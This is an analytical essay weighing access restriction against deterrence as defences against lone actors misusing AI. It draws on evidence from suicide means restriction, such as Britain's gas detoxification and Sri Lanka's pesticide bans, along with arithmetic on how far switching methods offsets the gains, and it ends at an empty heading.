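# Restricting Access or Deterring Attackers: What Means Restriction Evidence Says About AI Misuse by Individuals

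## What do means restriction and deterrence mean, and why compare them for AI?

Governments deal with deliberate violence mainly by finding and punishing the people who commit it, and the prospect of punishment deters people who fear it. Some attackers do not fear it because they expect to die in the attack or do not care what happens to them afterwards. Such people are undeterrable actors, meaning that no available punishment would change their decision.

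Threats are of little use in suicide prevention either, and people in that field have long relied on means restriction. Means restriction makes a method of causing death or injury harder for everyone to obtain or use, whatever their intentions. For example, legislators have changed the rules for selling medicines and pesticides, and engineers have put barriers on bridges. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) surveys 20 systematic reviews and concludes that several such measures work, although it rates 12 of them critically low in quality.

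Artificial intelligence raises the question of whether the same approach would work against attacks on other people. If an AI model could guide users through making a weapon, a few of them might want to kill and have no fear of prison. Most of the worry is about lone actors, who plan and carry out attacks without direction from a group. Keeping the dangerous capability from them may be better than relying on the threat of legal punishment.

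### Four ways to prevent an attack

Suppose a hospital ward keeps a stock of medicines, and somebody whom the hospital cannot name may want to poison a patient with them.

The hospital can lock the cabinet, which is means restriction. The lock stops or slows anyone without a key, so the hospital doesn't have to identify the poisoner. But it also slows an honest nurse who has left her key at home. The poisoner may still switch to a different method, which is substitution, or try the same one on another ward, which is displacement.

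The law sets a long prison sentence for poisoning. This is deterrence by punishment, which means preventing an act by making people expect to suffer for it afterwards. The sentence doesn't make the medicines harder to get, so it works only if a would-be poisoner knows of it, expects to receive it and wants to avoid it.

A guard in plain view of the cabinet gives him a different reason to stay away, because he concludes that he would not get the medicines out of the room. Preventing an act by making people expect it to fail is called deterrence by denial. Interdiction means finding and stopping a particular person before the act, as when a nurse reports a colleague's threats and the police arrest him on his way to work. It cannot begin until someone has identified the person.

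Means restriction and deterrence are ways a measure can work, and most real measures work in more than one way. A lock in plain sight may also persuade the poisoner not to try, the guard can physically stop him, and prison keeps a convicted poisoner off the ward for years.

Means restriction is most easily confused with deterrence by denial, and military writers have had the same trouble. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, traces the confusion to two traditions of strategic thought. Writers on nuclear weapons treated denial as a way to change an adversary's mind, which means the adversary has to see it. Writers on sea power cared more about what the adversary could physically do, and for them denial was useful even if it persuaded nobody. Zilincik gives the example of a society that makes itself more resilient to terrorism, which may frustrate the terrorist's aims but still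 leaves him able to do whatever he wants. Means restriction belongs with the naval idea, because a lock works even against someone who doesn't know it exists.

Deterrence, by contrast, works through a calculation in the attacker's head. The UK government (2019), in its military doctrine on the subject, writes the calculation as an inequality. Deterrence succeeds when

(perceived benefit of acting − perceived cost of acting) < (perceived benefit of restraint − perceived cost of restraint)

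Punishment makes an attacker expect worse consequences from acting. Denial lowers the benefit he expects, chiefly by making success look less likely. Both depend on what the attacker believes, so a real penalty he doesn't believe in adds nothing. The consequences he expects from holding back can also outweigh everything else. If he thinks his existence depends on going ahead, restraint looks ruinous to him, and the deterrer needs a great deal of leverage. Means restriction can succeed even when the attacker still expects to do better by acting, because it removes the option or makes it much harder to carry out.

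In *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2018), a paper for the research organisation RAND, King Mallory writes that deterrence requires a target who values something the deterrer can put at risk, and that nobody can deter an opponent who is totally insensitive to risk. He adds that conduct that looks reckless from outside may rest on a sober assessment, which is a reason not to call an attacker undeterrable too quickly. He also describes two strategies that do not depend on persuasion. Prevention deprives an adversary of a capability before the threat is imminent, while preemption forestalls an attack that seems close. These correspond roughly to means restriction and interdiction, although Mallory's prevention targets a known adversary and means restriction applies to everybody.

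### How AI could join motive to ability

The argument that makes this comparison urgent predates today's AI. Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made it in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* magazine essay. He wrote that in the twentieth century, nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and protected information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. He expected the twenty-first century's genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither large facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." The result would be "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". His example was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs over 17 years. Joy thought we were lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular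 biologist.

Dario Amodei quotes Joy's passage in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and applies it to AI, but he leaves out the sentence about knowledge alone, the one that matters most for means restriction. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he both sells the technology and decides on some of the restrictions.

Amodei starts from the premise that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Few such people want to kill strangers at great risk to their own future. He therefore suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, so that even fewer people have both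 than chance would predict.

They have occasionally coincided. Amodei names Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. He also names the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because even they could not make or obtain one.

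A handful of cases is weak evidence for a correlation between ability and motive, and many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against it. Amodei replies that we see a selected group. If attacks succeed only when the attacker is highly able, successful attackers will be able people, however ability and motive are related in the general population. This is a fair reply, but it also means that the record of successful attacks cannot confirm the correlation.

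Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task, compared with the other tools available. Amodei is less worried about models reciting facts than about models guiding an ordinary person through a long process over weeks or months and helping fix what goes wrong, as technical support does with a computer. That help would give the loner, who already has the motive, the virologist's ability.

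In a hypothetical country of ten million adults, 10,000 are able to carry out a mass killing and 1,000 want to. If the two traits are unrelated, we should expect about one person to have both. Without any more people wanting to kill, that figure rises to about 100 if AI gives the ability to one adult in ten at random, and to 1,000 if it gives the ability to everyone. This calculation leaves out the negative correlation, which would make the starting figure lower and the rise steeper. The argument mainly depends on ability being scarce now and common later.

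It also depends on the wish being real and strong enough to act on. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, reads the same history differently in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). He writes that bad actors have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a serious problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. If he is right that few people had the motive, giving more people the ability changes less than Amodei fears. The small number of past attacks fits both accounts. Aum Shinrikyo is some evidence for Amodei's account. He notes that a member trained in virology tried to produce biological agents and failed, so in that case at least, the motive existed without the ability. Amodei grants that most disturbed people may lack the patience for such a project. Evidence on how attackers respond to obstacles can help to settle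 that objection.

The spread of ability could also make punishment a weaker deterrent, though Amodei does not develop this point. A virologist with a career to protect is the kind of person deterrence suits, because he has something a court can take away. If ability spreads to people with less to lose, the threat of prison will restrain a smaller share of those who could carry out an attack, even if the law and the police are as effective as before.

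### The analogy and its weak points

If AI companies can supply the ability, they can also withhold it. Access restriction means any measure that keeps some users from a model's dangerous capabilities, such as refusals, filters, identity checks or withholding the model. In suicide prevention, making a lethal method harder to get has saved people whom nobody had identified as at risk and whom no threat would have deterred. By analogy, making dangerous AI capabilities harder to get should prevent attacks by people whom nobody has identified and whom punishment does not deter, and it should do more to stop them than a harsher or more certain penalty would.

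Criminologists have generalized from suicide prevention before. Clark and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, studied the fall in suicides in England and Wales after carbon monoxide was removed from the public gas supply. They took this as evidence that blocking opportunities can prevent even "deeply motivated acts", and applied the lesson to crime in general.

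In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) reach a compatible conclusion about AI without relying on evidence about suicide. They divide responses to misuse into limiting the capability, reducing the harm as it happens, and reacting afterwards, for example by punishing the culprit. They usually prefer the later stages because restricting a capability also obstructs good uses. For example, a question about breaking into a network may come from a criminal or from someone whose job is to defend it. They favour restricting capabilities when the later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available. An attacker who cannot be deterred and has a weapon of mass destruction clearly meets the first two conditions.

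However, Anderljung and Hazell offer an argument without measurements. No study has compared how access restriction and deterrence affect the rate of attacks, and attacks on the scale Amodei fears are so rare that a change in their rate would be very hard to detect. The comparison is an inference from other fields, and it could fail in at least three ways.

Suicide is not an attack on other people, so evidence about it may not apply to all attackers. Clark and Mayhew describe suicide as something people choose when their moral restraints are weak and they have a method at hand that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. Perhaps some mass killers choose in the same way. Others plainly do not. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 put a great deal of time and effort into their plan, and an obstacle that stops a person in a passing crisis might only delay people like them. Evidence about weapons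 restrictions is more relevant to attacks on others than evidence about suicide, and should probably count for more.

Knowledge is also harder to withdraw than a physical object. A gas company can remove the old gas from every kitchen by changing what flows through its pipes, but a published fact stays available to anyone who has a copy. According to Meta's essay, physical components are likely to be easier to control than the spread of knowledge. The essay calls for limits on the production and distribution of harmful materials, which is also means restriction, applied at a different point. But if Amodei is right that the danger lies in weeks of patient troubleshooting, restricting AI help is somewhat easier than this suggests, because such help is more like a service than a fact, and a company can decline to provide it.

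AI also has more suppliers than household gas did. Households drew their gas from a public supply, so a change to it reached all of them. AI models come from many companies in several countries, and Meta says rivals copy innovations within months. Some of these are open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Zuckerberg defends such models and warns that restricting what individuals can use leads to a concentration of power, especially if other nations restrict less. David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian think tank ASPI, replies in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* (2026) that users who can download a model can also remove its safeguards. Wroe also says that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his own strategy. This is slightly overstated, but Zuckerberg does want AI companies to keep reducing biological and chemical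 risks in their models.

A restriction may be worth having even if some people can get around it. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting models that predict toxic chemicals would leave fewer people capable of causing harm, even if some rogue actors could train their own models. How much that helps depends on who could still cause harm, and a person with the skill to train such a model may be the kind of attacker who needed the least help to begin with.

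## What happened to suicide rates when access to a method was cut?

Researchers who study means restriction mostly have to rely on changes that governments or industries made, because they can't run experiments such as replacing a poisonous gas supply in only half a country and comparing the results. They then have to judge whether suicides fell further than they would have without the change.

### How the studies work

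In the simplest design, researchers divide the suicide rate after a restriction by the rate before it. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 0.6 means a 40% fall. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries and calculated these ratios where the data allowed. They compared the year before each restriction with the fifth year after it for pesticides and medicines, or the tenth for gases, because gas supplies and cars change slowly. If the rate was already falling before the restriction, the ratio also includes the decline that would have happened without it.

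An interrupted time series deals with that by using many observations on each side of the change. In its basic form the researcher fits

log(expected deaths in a month) = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t × D)

where t is the number of months since the restriction (negative beforehand) and D is 0 before it and 1 after. The existing trend goes into b, any sudden jump into c and any change of trend into d. The jump, expressed as a rate ratio, is e^c. If hospital care had been improving steadily for years, most of its effect would go into b and would not flatter the restriction. The design gives no protection against a second cause that arrives in the same month. Only four of the 62 studies that Lim and colleagues reviewed used it, and all four concerned medicines in England and Wales.

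Comparison regions help rule out causes that act everywhere at once. *The New Forest Suicide Prevention Initiative (NFSPI)* examines suicides in the car parks of an English forest, where signs giving a helpline number were put up. Deaths there fell from 10 a year to 3.3. Suicides in the whole registration district also fell, while comparable forest districts saw no significant change, so a national improvement is an unlikely explanation. The signs did not restrict access to a method, and the numbers are small, but few studies of means restriction have such a clean comparison.

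Researchers also need to count both deaths by the restricted method and deaths by all methods. Suppose a country has 100 suicides a year, 40 of them by one method, and after a restriction it has 5 by that method and 75 by others. The count for that method alone suggests that the restriction prevented 35 deaths, but total deaths fell by only 20. The total can also be misleading, because if a recession caused the 15 extra deaths by other methods, the restriction did prevent 35. And if the method had accounted for only 3 of the 100 deaths, it could disappear without a noticeable change in the total, which varies by more than that from year to year.

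### British gas

In the early 1960s the gas piped into British homes contained carbon monoxide, and gas poisoning accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales. The industry gradually removed the carbon monoxide, and by 1975 hardly anyone was dying from domestic gas. Clarke and Mayhew report that annual suicides fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides were increasing in most other European countries. Forty per cent of the 1963 total is about 2,290 gas suicides, and the fall of 2,021 in all suicides was almost nine-tenths of that number.

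Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, had already studied suicides in England and Wales and in Scotland from 1960 to 1971. Gas suicides fell in every age and sex group, in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas. He checked whether a new classification of causes of death, or coroners recording suicides as accidents, could have produced the pattern, and concluded that a simple causal explanation was likely. He did not think that better psychiatric services or voluntary agencies could have had such an effect. Suicides by other methods generally increased, in some groups markedly.

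The economy doesn't explain the fall. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, point out that unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971 while suicide fell, contrary to earlier British experience. Between 1955 and 1980, suicides by methods other than gas correlated with unemployment at 0.88. Some of the increase in other methods may therefore have come from people losing their jobs rather than switching from gas. This is only suggestive, since any two series that drift upwards together will correlate strongly.

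However, part of the national decline in suicides must have had a cause other than the removal of carbon monoxide from gas. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, re-examined the figures for 1950 to 1975 and found the most striking declines among older men. Among women and younger men, a rise in drug overdoses partly offset the fall in gas deaths, which looks like substitution. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly and suicides by every other method fell. Removing carbon monoxide could hardly have reduced suicides by methods that didn't involve gas.

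Results elsewhere make the British result look less typical. The table uses figures that Lim and colleagues collected, with the share of suicides calculated from their rates.

| Country and period | Gas as a share of suicides beforehand | Change in gas suicides | Change in all suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 43% | −85% | −33% |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | 16% | −52% | −18% |
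| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 46% | −95% | −10% |
| United States, 1950 to 1970 | 6% | −97% | +2% |
| West Germany, 1963 to 1976 | 12% | −97% | +12% |
| Australia, 1960 to 1970 | 13% | −58% | +17% |
| Japan, 1969 to 1982 | 8% | −42% | +20% |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | 21% | −97% | +31% |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | 4% | −87% | +34% |

Total suicides rose in six of the nine countries, and in most of those six, switching to other methods cannot be the main reason. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people while suicides by other methods rose by 34. Even if everyone who would have used gas had died by another method, that would account for only two-fifths of that rise. In Belgium it would account for a tenth. But this doesn't show that people did not switch. The Dutch figures fit either complete switching plus an unrelated rise, or no switching and a larger unrelated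 rise. Clark and Mayhew (1989) reached much the same position in *Crime as Opportunity*, arguing that a growing tendency to suicide had masked the benefit in Scotland and the Netherlands, but conceding that their evidence did not rule out switching.

Scotland is the hardest case for means restriction, because gas was as important a method there as in England and Wales. Its gas suicides fell by 4.0 per 100,000, but its total fell by only 0.9 because a rise in other methods offset about three-quarters of the decline. Crombie, in *Suicide in England and Wales and in Scotland*, attributes the difference between the two places' overall trends to people over 45, and finds that differences in gas suicides did not cause it. If so, the change in gas probably reduced suicides in England and Wales by less than the raw total suggests, and in Scotland by more.

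Lim and colleagues tested whether people switch to other methods by pooling 29 restrictions on gas, exhaust fumes, pesticides and medicines. If everyone switched, they reasoned, each fall in deaths from the restricted poison would go with an equal rise in deaths by other methods, and a line through the data would have a slope of −1. They found a slope of −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14. This is weaker evidence against complete switching than it looks, because they predicted the change in deaths from the restricted poison from the change in deaths by other methods, which also rose and fell for many unrelated reasons. That noise flattens the line, so complete switching could also have produced a slope much flatter than −1.

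Better evidence comes from periods when a method became more common. If people who want to die use whatever is at hand, a new method should replace old ones without changing the total. *Suicide epidemics* covers three periods in which gassing was spreading, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Total suicides rose in five of the six comparisons (men and women in each period). Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, the gassing rate rose from 1.1 to 8.5 per 100,000, while the rate for all other methods barely changed, from 21.0 to 20.1. The total rose by 29%. Hard times between the wars could have raised the suicide rate, but it would be odd if they had increased suicides by only one method.

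### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

Sri Lanka's suicide rate rose eightfold between 1950 and 1995, to 47 per 100,000, one of the highest in the world. Pesticides accounted for about four in five of the deaths, and many small farmers kept them at home. The government banned the most toxic products in stages from 1984, and by the mid-1990s it had banned all those in the World Health Organization's highest hazard class. By 2005 the suicide rate had halved. According to the University of Bristol, David Gunnell and colleagues counted 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the ten years before.

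That is a before-and-after count, and the fall in suicides doesn't line up perfectly with the bans. Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2014), in *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, found that rates among people aged 17 to 25 had stopped rising or begun to fall in the early 1980s, before the bans took effect. They suggest that growing awareness may have changed how shops and households handled pesticides, and that young women were leaving for jobs in cities and abroad, where they had less access to pesticides or were no longer counted in the police figures. Earlier bans, in 1970 and 1976, had made little difference. Doctors were also getting better at treating poisoning, and *Prospective policy analysis* describes a 1998 national prevention strategy whose aims included improving survival after poisoning. The civil war is a poor explanation for the trend, since suicides were rising before it began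 and started to fall 14 years before it ended.

Still, the fall was in self-poisoning deaths, as expected from a pesticide ban. These fell from 42 per 100,000 in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12. Deaths by the next most common method rose from 3 per 100,000 in the mid-1970s to 8. Some people may have switched methods, but the increase of 5 is much smaller than the fall of 31.

The government restricted three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011, and Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, had enough data to compare what happened next with a forecast. They fitted the trend for 2001 to 2010 and extended it to 2015. The results show how much the choice of design matters:

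| | Rate per 100,000 in 2011 | Rate in 2015 | Deaths in 2015 compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide suicides | 8.5 | 4.2 | 937 fewer |
| Other suicides | 9.9 | 10.1 | 394 more |
| All suicides | 18.3 | 14.3 | 495 fewer |

Deaths by other methods had been declining, and there were 23% more of them than expected from that trend, enough to cancel about two-fifths of the gain. The simple count shows a rise of only 2%, which makes switching look trivial because it ignores the earlier decline. (Knipe and colleagues fitted a separate model for each row, so the last column doesn't add up exactly.) Total suicides were still 14% below the forecast, with a confidence interval from 6% to 21%.

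Knipe and colleagues also considered other explanations. Farmers had been using less pesticide in general, but use rose somewhat in 2013 while pesticide suicides kept falling. They argue that better health care and falling unemployment would not produce a sudden drop. This argument is only partly persuasive, because the fall was steep but not very sudden. Pesticide suicides were 10% below the forecast in 2011 and 51% below it in 2015. If farmers were using up old stock, the decline would be gradual, but a gradual decline is also harder to distinguish from the effects of other gradual changes.

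Hospital records show a sharper change than the police data. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) uses an interrupted time series of 79,780 patients admitted to ten hospitals between 2002 and 2019, excluding the years when the restrictions were being introduced. After the 2008–2011 bans, pesticides' share of all poisonings fell by 15%, adjusted for age and sex, and the proportion of pesticide poisoning patients who died fell by 67%. Some people turned to medicines or household chemicals, but most of the benefit seems to have come from people still taking pesticides but surviving. Hospital figures miss anyone who died before admission, and a share of poisonings is not a population rate, so this evidence complements the police data but doesn't replace them.

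Removing an option helps only if the remaining options are safer. By 2015 the government had also restricted four much less toxic pesticides, for reasons unrelated to acute poisoning. At the same hospitals, pesticide poisonings did not fall, and their case fatality roughly doubled. This estimate is less precise because Noghrehchi and colleagues had fewer patients by then (the ratio could be anywhere from 1.39 to 2.83), but the increase is what one would expect if some people used something more dangerous in place of the product they could no longer buy.

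*Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that the country has cut its suicide rate by 70% since 1995 and saved 93,000 lives, mostly through pesticide regulation. The number of lives saved depends on a guess about what would have happened without the regulation, and the estimate starts from 1995, when the rate peaked. We can be much more confident that regulation reduced suicides than about the size of the reduction.

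Bans in other countries mostly had similar results. Steeg and colleagues surveyed systematic reviews and gave most weight to a high-quality review of studies published since 2017. The better studies in that review found that pesticide suicides fell by 28% to 61% and all suicides by 7% to 45%. South Korea banned one pesticide in 2011–2012, and its pesticide suicide rate had halved by 2013. Its overall suicide rate also fell, but the absolute drop was nearly twice the drop in pesticide suicides, so the ban cannot have been the only cause. In Taiwan, pesticide suicides fell by two-thirds between 1987 and 2010. Total suicides fell at first, then rose above their starting level during years of rising unemployment.

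### Half-measures and paracetamol

Weaker controls on pesticides have done less. Britain and Ireland required buyers of one dangerous product to hold an occupational licence, and deaths from it kept rising, although Finland had more success with a similar rule. The most rigorous test of a weaker control is a randomised trial in rural Sri Lanka that gave households lockable containers for their pesticides (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017, *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*). The University of Bristol's *Highly hazardous pesticides* reports that across 180 villages the containers had no effect on self-poisoning or suicide. A locked container stops only people without a key, and the person at risk may well have one.

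Catalytic converters remove most of the carbon monoxide from car exhaust, but governments required them only in new cars. Unlike the change to household gas, this rule left older cars dangerous until they were scrapped. Consistent with this partial coverage, Lim and colleagues found mixed results. Exhaust suicides fell by more than half in England and Wales, Scotland, Switzerland and Denmark, but rose by 36% in Australia in the decade after converters were introduced. A restriction on AI would have the same weakness if it left older or foreign models in circulation.

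Britain's limits on paracetamol packs only partly restrict access, but they may have worked. Since 1998, shops have been able to sell the painkiller only in small packs, with a higher limit for pharmacies. A determined person can still visit several shops, so the rule mainly affects how much people have at home and how much trouble it takes to get more.

Steeg and colleagues report that five of six studies found fewer hospital admissions for self-poisoning, with falls of 11% to 31%. Researchers have disagreed about the effect on deaths. The early studies followed up for only a year or two and got mixed results. Deaths from paracetamol fell, but so did deaths from other medicines and poisons, to which the rule did not apply. If overdose deaths were falling in general, the rule may have caused little of the fall in paracetamol deaths.

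The main reply is a longer interrupted time series study by Keith Hawton and colleagues at Oxford. Lim and colleagues list it as finding a 43% reduction in paracetamol suicides, and the yearly number fell from 149 in 1997 to 69 in 2009. This kind of analysis allows for the decline that was already under way, which answers part of the objection, but it cannot rule out another influence on overdoses that began at about the same time, such as a change in prescribing or treatment.

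Total suicides can't settle whether the pack limits saved lives either. England and Wales had 4,830 suicides in 1997 and 4,682 in 2009. Paracetamol accounted for about 3% of the 1997 deaths, so a real reduction of 80 deaths a year would be very hard to see in the total. Lim and colleagues found no change in suicides by other methods (a ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.02). This suggests that people did not switch methods, but the interval allows for a 2% rise, which would be about as many deaths as the pack limits are supposed to have prevented. The same problem arises with a prescription painkiller withdrawn between 2005 and 2007. Deaths from the drug fell by 61%, but the fall in total suicides was not statistically significant.

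### Army weapons, bridges and firearm laws

Israeli soldiers, most of them young conscripts, used to take their weapons home at weekends. In 2006 the army began requiring them to leave the weapons on base. Lubin and colleagues (2010) found that the suicide rate among soldiers then fell by 40%, mostly because firearm suicides at weekends fell. The weekday rate did not change significantly.

Weekdays serve as a comparison here, because better psychiatric care or happier recruits should have reduced suicides on weekdays as well as weekends. Soldiers also got their weapons back every week, so anyone who had only postponed suicide could have carried it out on base, and there is no sign in the weekday figures that many did. This makes the case unusually informative about whether people who lose access to a method only postpone suicide. But the case is small, with a few dozen deaths a year at most,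 and there is no second army to compare with. The Israeli army was also expanding its other suicide prevention work in the same period.

Barriers at places where people jump have produced the largest effects of any restriction, counting only deaths at the site. Steeg and colleagues cite a high-quality review that pooled 12 studies and found a rate ratio of 0.09 (interval 0.03 to 0.27), a fall of about 91%, though individual results varied a great deal. Ten reviews cover this subject, but they draw on the same 22 primary studies, so their agreement doesn't amount to ten independent confirmations. Steeg and colleagues put the overlap between the reviews at 35%, on an index where anything above 15% counts as very high.

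The effect on other sites is less clear. One pooled analysis of seven studies found no significant increase elsewhere, but its estimate, a 46% rise with an interval from a 16% fall to a rise of more than 150%, is too imprecise to rule out displacement. An older analysis found an 86% fall at the barriers and a 44% rise at nearby sites. Lim and colleagues give its net result as a 28% fall in all suicides by jumping, which implies that roughly two-fifths of the deaths avoided at the barriers happened at another site instead. These studies can seldom show whether total suicides changed, because a single bridge accounts for too few of a region's deaths.

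Workers finished installing a net along San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge at the start of 2024. About 30 people a year had died by suicide there in the preceding years, and eight did in 2024. That fall of nearly three-quarters is consistent with results from other bridges and too large to put down to chance. But the count covers only one site in the net's first year, and it doesn't show how many people died by suicide elsewhere in the region.

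Firearm laws have the weakest record of the measures that Steeg and colleagues cover. A recent review of 27 studies, 25 of them American, linked restrictions to fewer suicides, but the effects were small and the studies had serious flaws. American households may own several guns, and a law on new purchases doesn't remove them. Poor data on gun ownership also make it hard to tell how much a law reduced access. Among young people, five of six studies found that firearm suicides fell after restrictions, but overall suicides did not, possibly because few youth suicides in those countries had involved firearms. Few firearm laws reduce access as completely as the Israeli army could by taking weapons out of every soldier's home on the same weekend.

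Steeg and colleagues graded most of the reviews they covered "critically low", which means a review had two or more serious faults in how it was done. The usual faults were failing to register a plan in advance and failing to explain why particular studies were left out. Some of the reviews are older than the register for such plans. We can infer little from the grade about whether bans and barriers work. The 179 primary studies, which Steeg and colleagues did not grade themselves, have more serious weaknesses. Nearly all are observational, and almost all except those on pesticides come from rich countries.

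## When do people switch to another method, and how much does switching undo?

The results from Sri Lanka suggest that means restriction saves lives even though some people switch to another method. Researchers give three reasons why switching should undo only part of the benefit: many suicidal crises are short, people often prefer a particular method, and those who do switch may use something less lethal and survive.

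### Do crises pass?

Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues (2011), in *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, call delay the fundamental assumption behind means restriction. If an obstacle holds someone up until the period of high risk is over, there may be no second attempt. They treat it as generally recognised that crises are short, but give no figures for how long they last.

The best-known evidence is indirect. In *Where Are They Now?*, Richard Seiden (1978) followed up 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, so most had not gone on to kill themselves elsewhere or by another method.

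However, somebody noticed these people and stepped in, which is interdiction, and that contact may have led to treatment or support that a barrier does not provide. People who hesitate long enough for somebody to reach them may also be less determined than those who don't. And the remaining 6% or so is still far more than one would expect in the general population.

Risk can also return after a crisis has passed. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed people for 37 years after self-poisoning and found that suicides were still occurring near the end of that period. It cites a common estimate that 10% to 15% of people who attempt suicide eventually die by it, with the highest risk in the first months and years. This limits the argument from short crises but doesn't refute it, because most people who survive an attempt never die by suicide. A permanent barrier will also still be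 there in the next crisis, unlike the passer-by who intervened in the last one.

Gun purchases provide some evidence about timing. Sarchiapone and colleagues report that the risk of suicide by firearm drops steeply once a week has passed since the purchase. This would happen if some people bought a gun during a crisis that then ended, but also if the most determined buyers died in the first week and left a lower-risk group behind. The Israeli army's figures are better evidence, because weekday suicides did not clearly rise after soldiers had to leave their weapons on base at weekends.

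### Do people stick to one method?

Rosen (1975), in *Suicide Survivors*, interviewed seven of the ten known survivors of jumps from San Francisco's two large bridges and found that they associated suicide with the Golden Gate Bridge in particular. This suggests that some people are attached to one place and would not treat another bridge as equivalent, but seven survivors are too few to show how common this is.

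Sarchiapone and colleagues describe a comparison of suicide rates in the five counties of New York City. Rates for methods that were equally available everywhere were similar across the counties, and all the difference between counties came from methods that were easier to obtain in some than in others. If people without access to one method had switched to another, the counties with fewer options should have had more suicides by the methods available to everyone. The counties surely differed in other ways, but those differences would probably have affected the rates for universally available methods too.

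Some people have only a weak preference for the method they use. According to the same review, people who survived an overdose often said they had chosen it because the drugs were already in the house. Someone who chooses the most accessible method might switch to the next most accessible one if the first were unavailable. For such people, means restriction can help only if the crisis is short or the substitute is less dangerous.

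People also seem to switch more readily between similar methods (*Methods of Suicide Used by People With Cancer*, 2026). Ireland's withdrawal of a prescription painkiller is consistent with this. Intentional overdoses of the drug fell by 84%, while those of other prescription painkillers of the same type rose by 44%. The rise involved fewer overdoses than the fall, so switching undid only part of the gain.

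Some groups also switch more than others. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* found that as poisoning deaths dropped sharply between 1983 and 1993, other methods did not rise to compensate in either sex or any age group. But in the earlier studies it reviews, switching appeared mostly among young people or men. After the change in British gas, it appeared among women and younger men. These results show no consistent pattern that would let a government predict who will switch.

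### How much does switching undo?

The third reason, that substitutes may be less lethal, means that even people who switch can benefit. Suppose a restriction blocks N attempts by a method with case fatality f. A share s of the people blocked switch to a method with case fatality g, and the rest make no attempt. Without the restriction, N × f people would have died. With it, N × s × g die. If h is the substitute's case fatality divided by the original's (h = g/f), the second figure equals N × f × s × h, so

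share of deaths prevented = 1 − s × h

In an invented example, a restriction blocks 1,000 attempts that would have caused 500 deaths at 50% case fatality. If 40% of the people switch to a method with 10% case fatality, their 400 attempts cause 40 deaths, so the restriction prevents 460 deaths. Here h is 0.2 (10% ÷ 50%), and the share of deaths prevented is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92. If 80% instead switch to a method with 70% case fatality, their 800 attempts cause 560 deaths, 60 more than without the restriction.

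If the substitute is no more lethal than the original, a restriction cannot increase deaths in this model, even if everyone switches. If the substitute is more lethal, the restriction increases deaths once s exceeds 1/h, which is about 71% in the second example. Something similar may have happened in Sri Lanka when it restricted some of its less toxic pesticides and case fatality rose.

The formula allows each person only one further attempt, so s has to include people who wait months before trying again. The value of h has to be the one for the people who switch. Knipe and colleagues say the net effect depends on suicidal intent as well as the lethality of the two methods. If the most determined people are the ones who switch, a substitute may kill a larger share of them than of its usual users.

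Death statistics usually give only the product s × h. After Sri Lanka's restrictions of 2008 to 2011, extra deaths by other methods offset about two-fifths of the gain, so s × h was about 0.4. Perhaps 40% of people switched to something equally lethal (s = 0.4, h = 1), or 80% switched to something half as lethal (s = 0.8, h = 0.5). The difference hardly matters for suicide prevention, but it matters a great deal when applying the result to attackers, who may switch more often than suicidal people do and may find a different weapon or AI model just as effective.

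### The Toronto barrier

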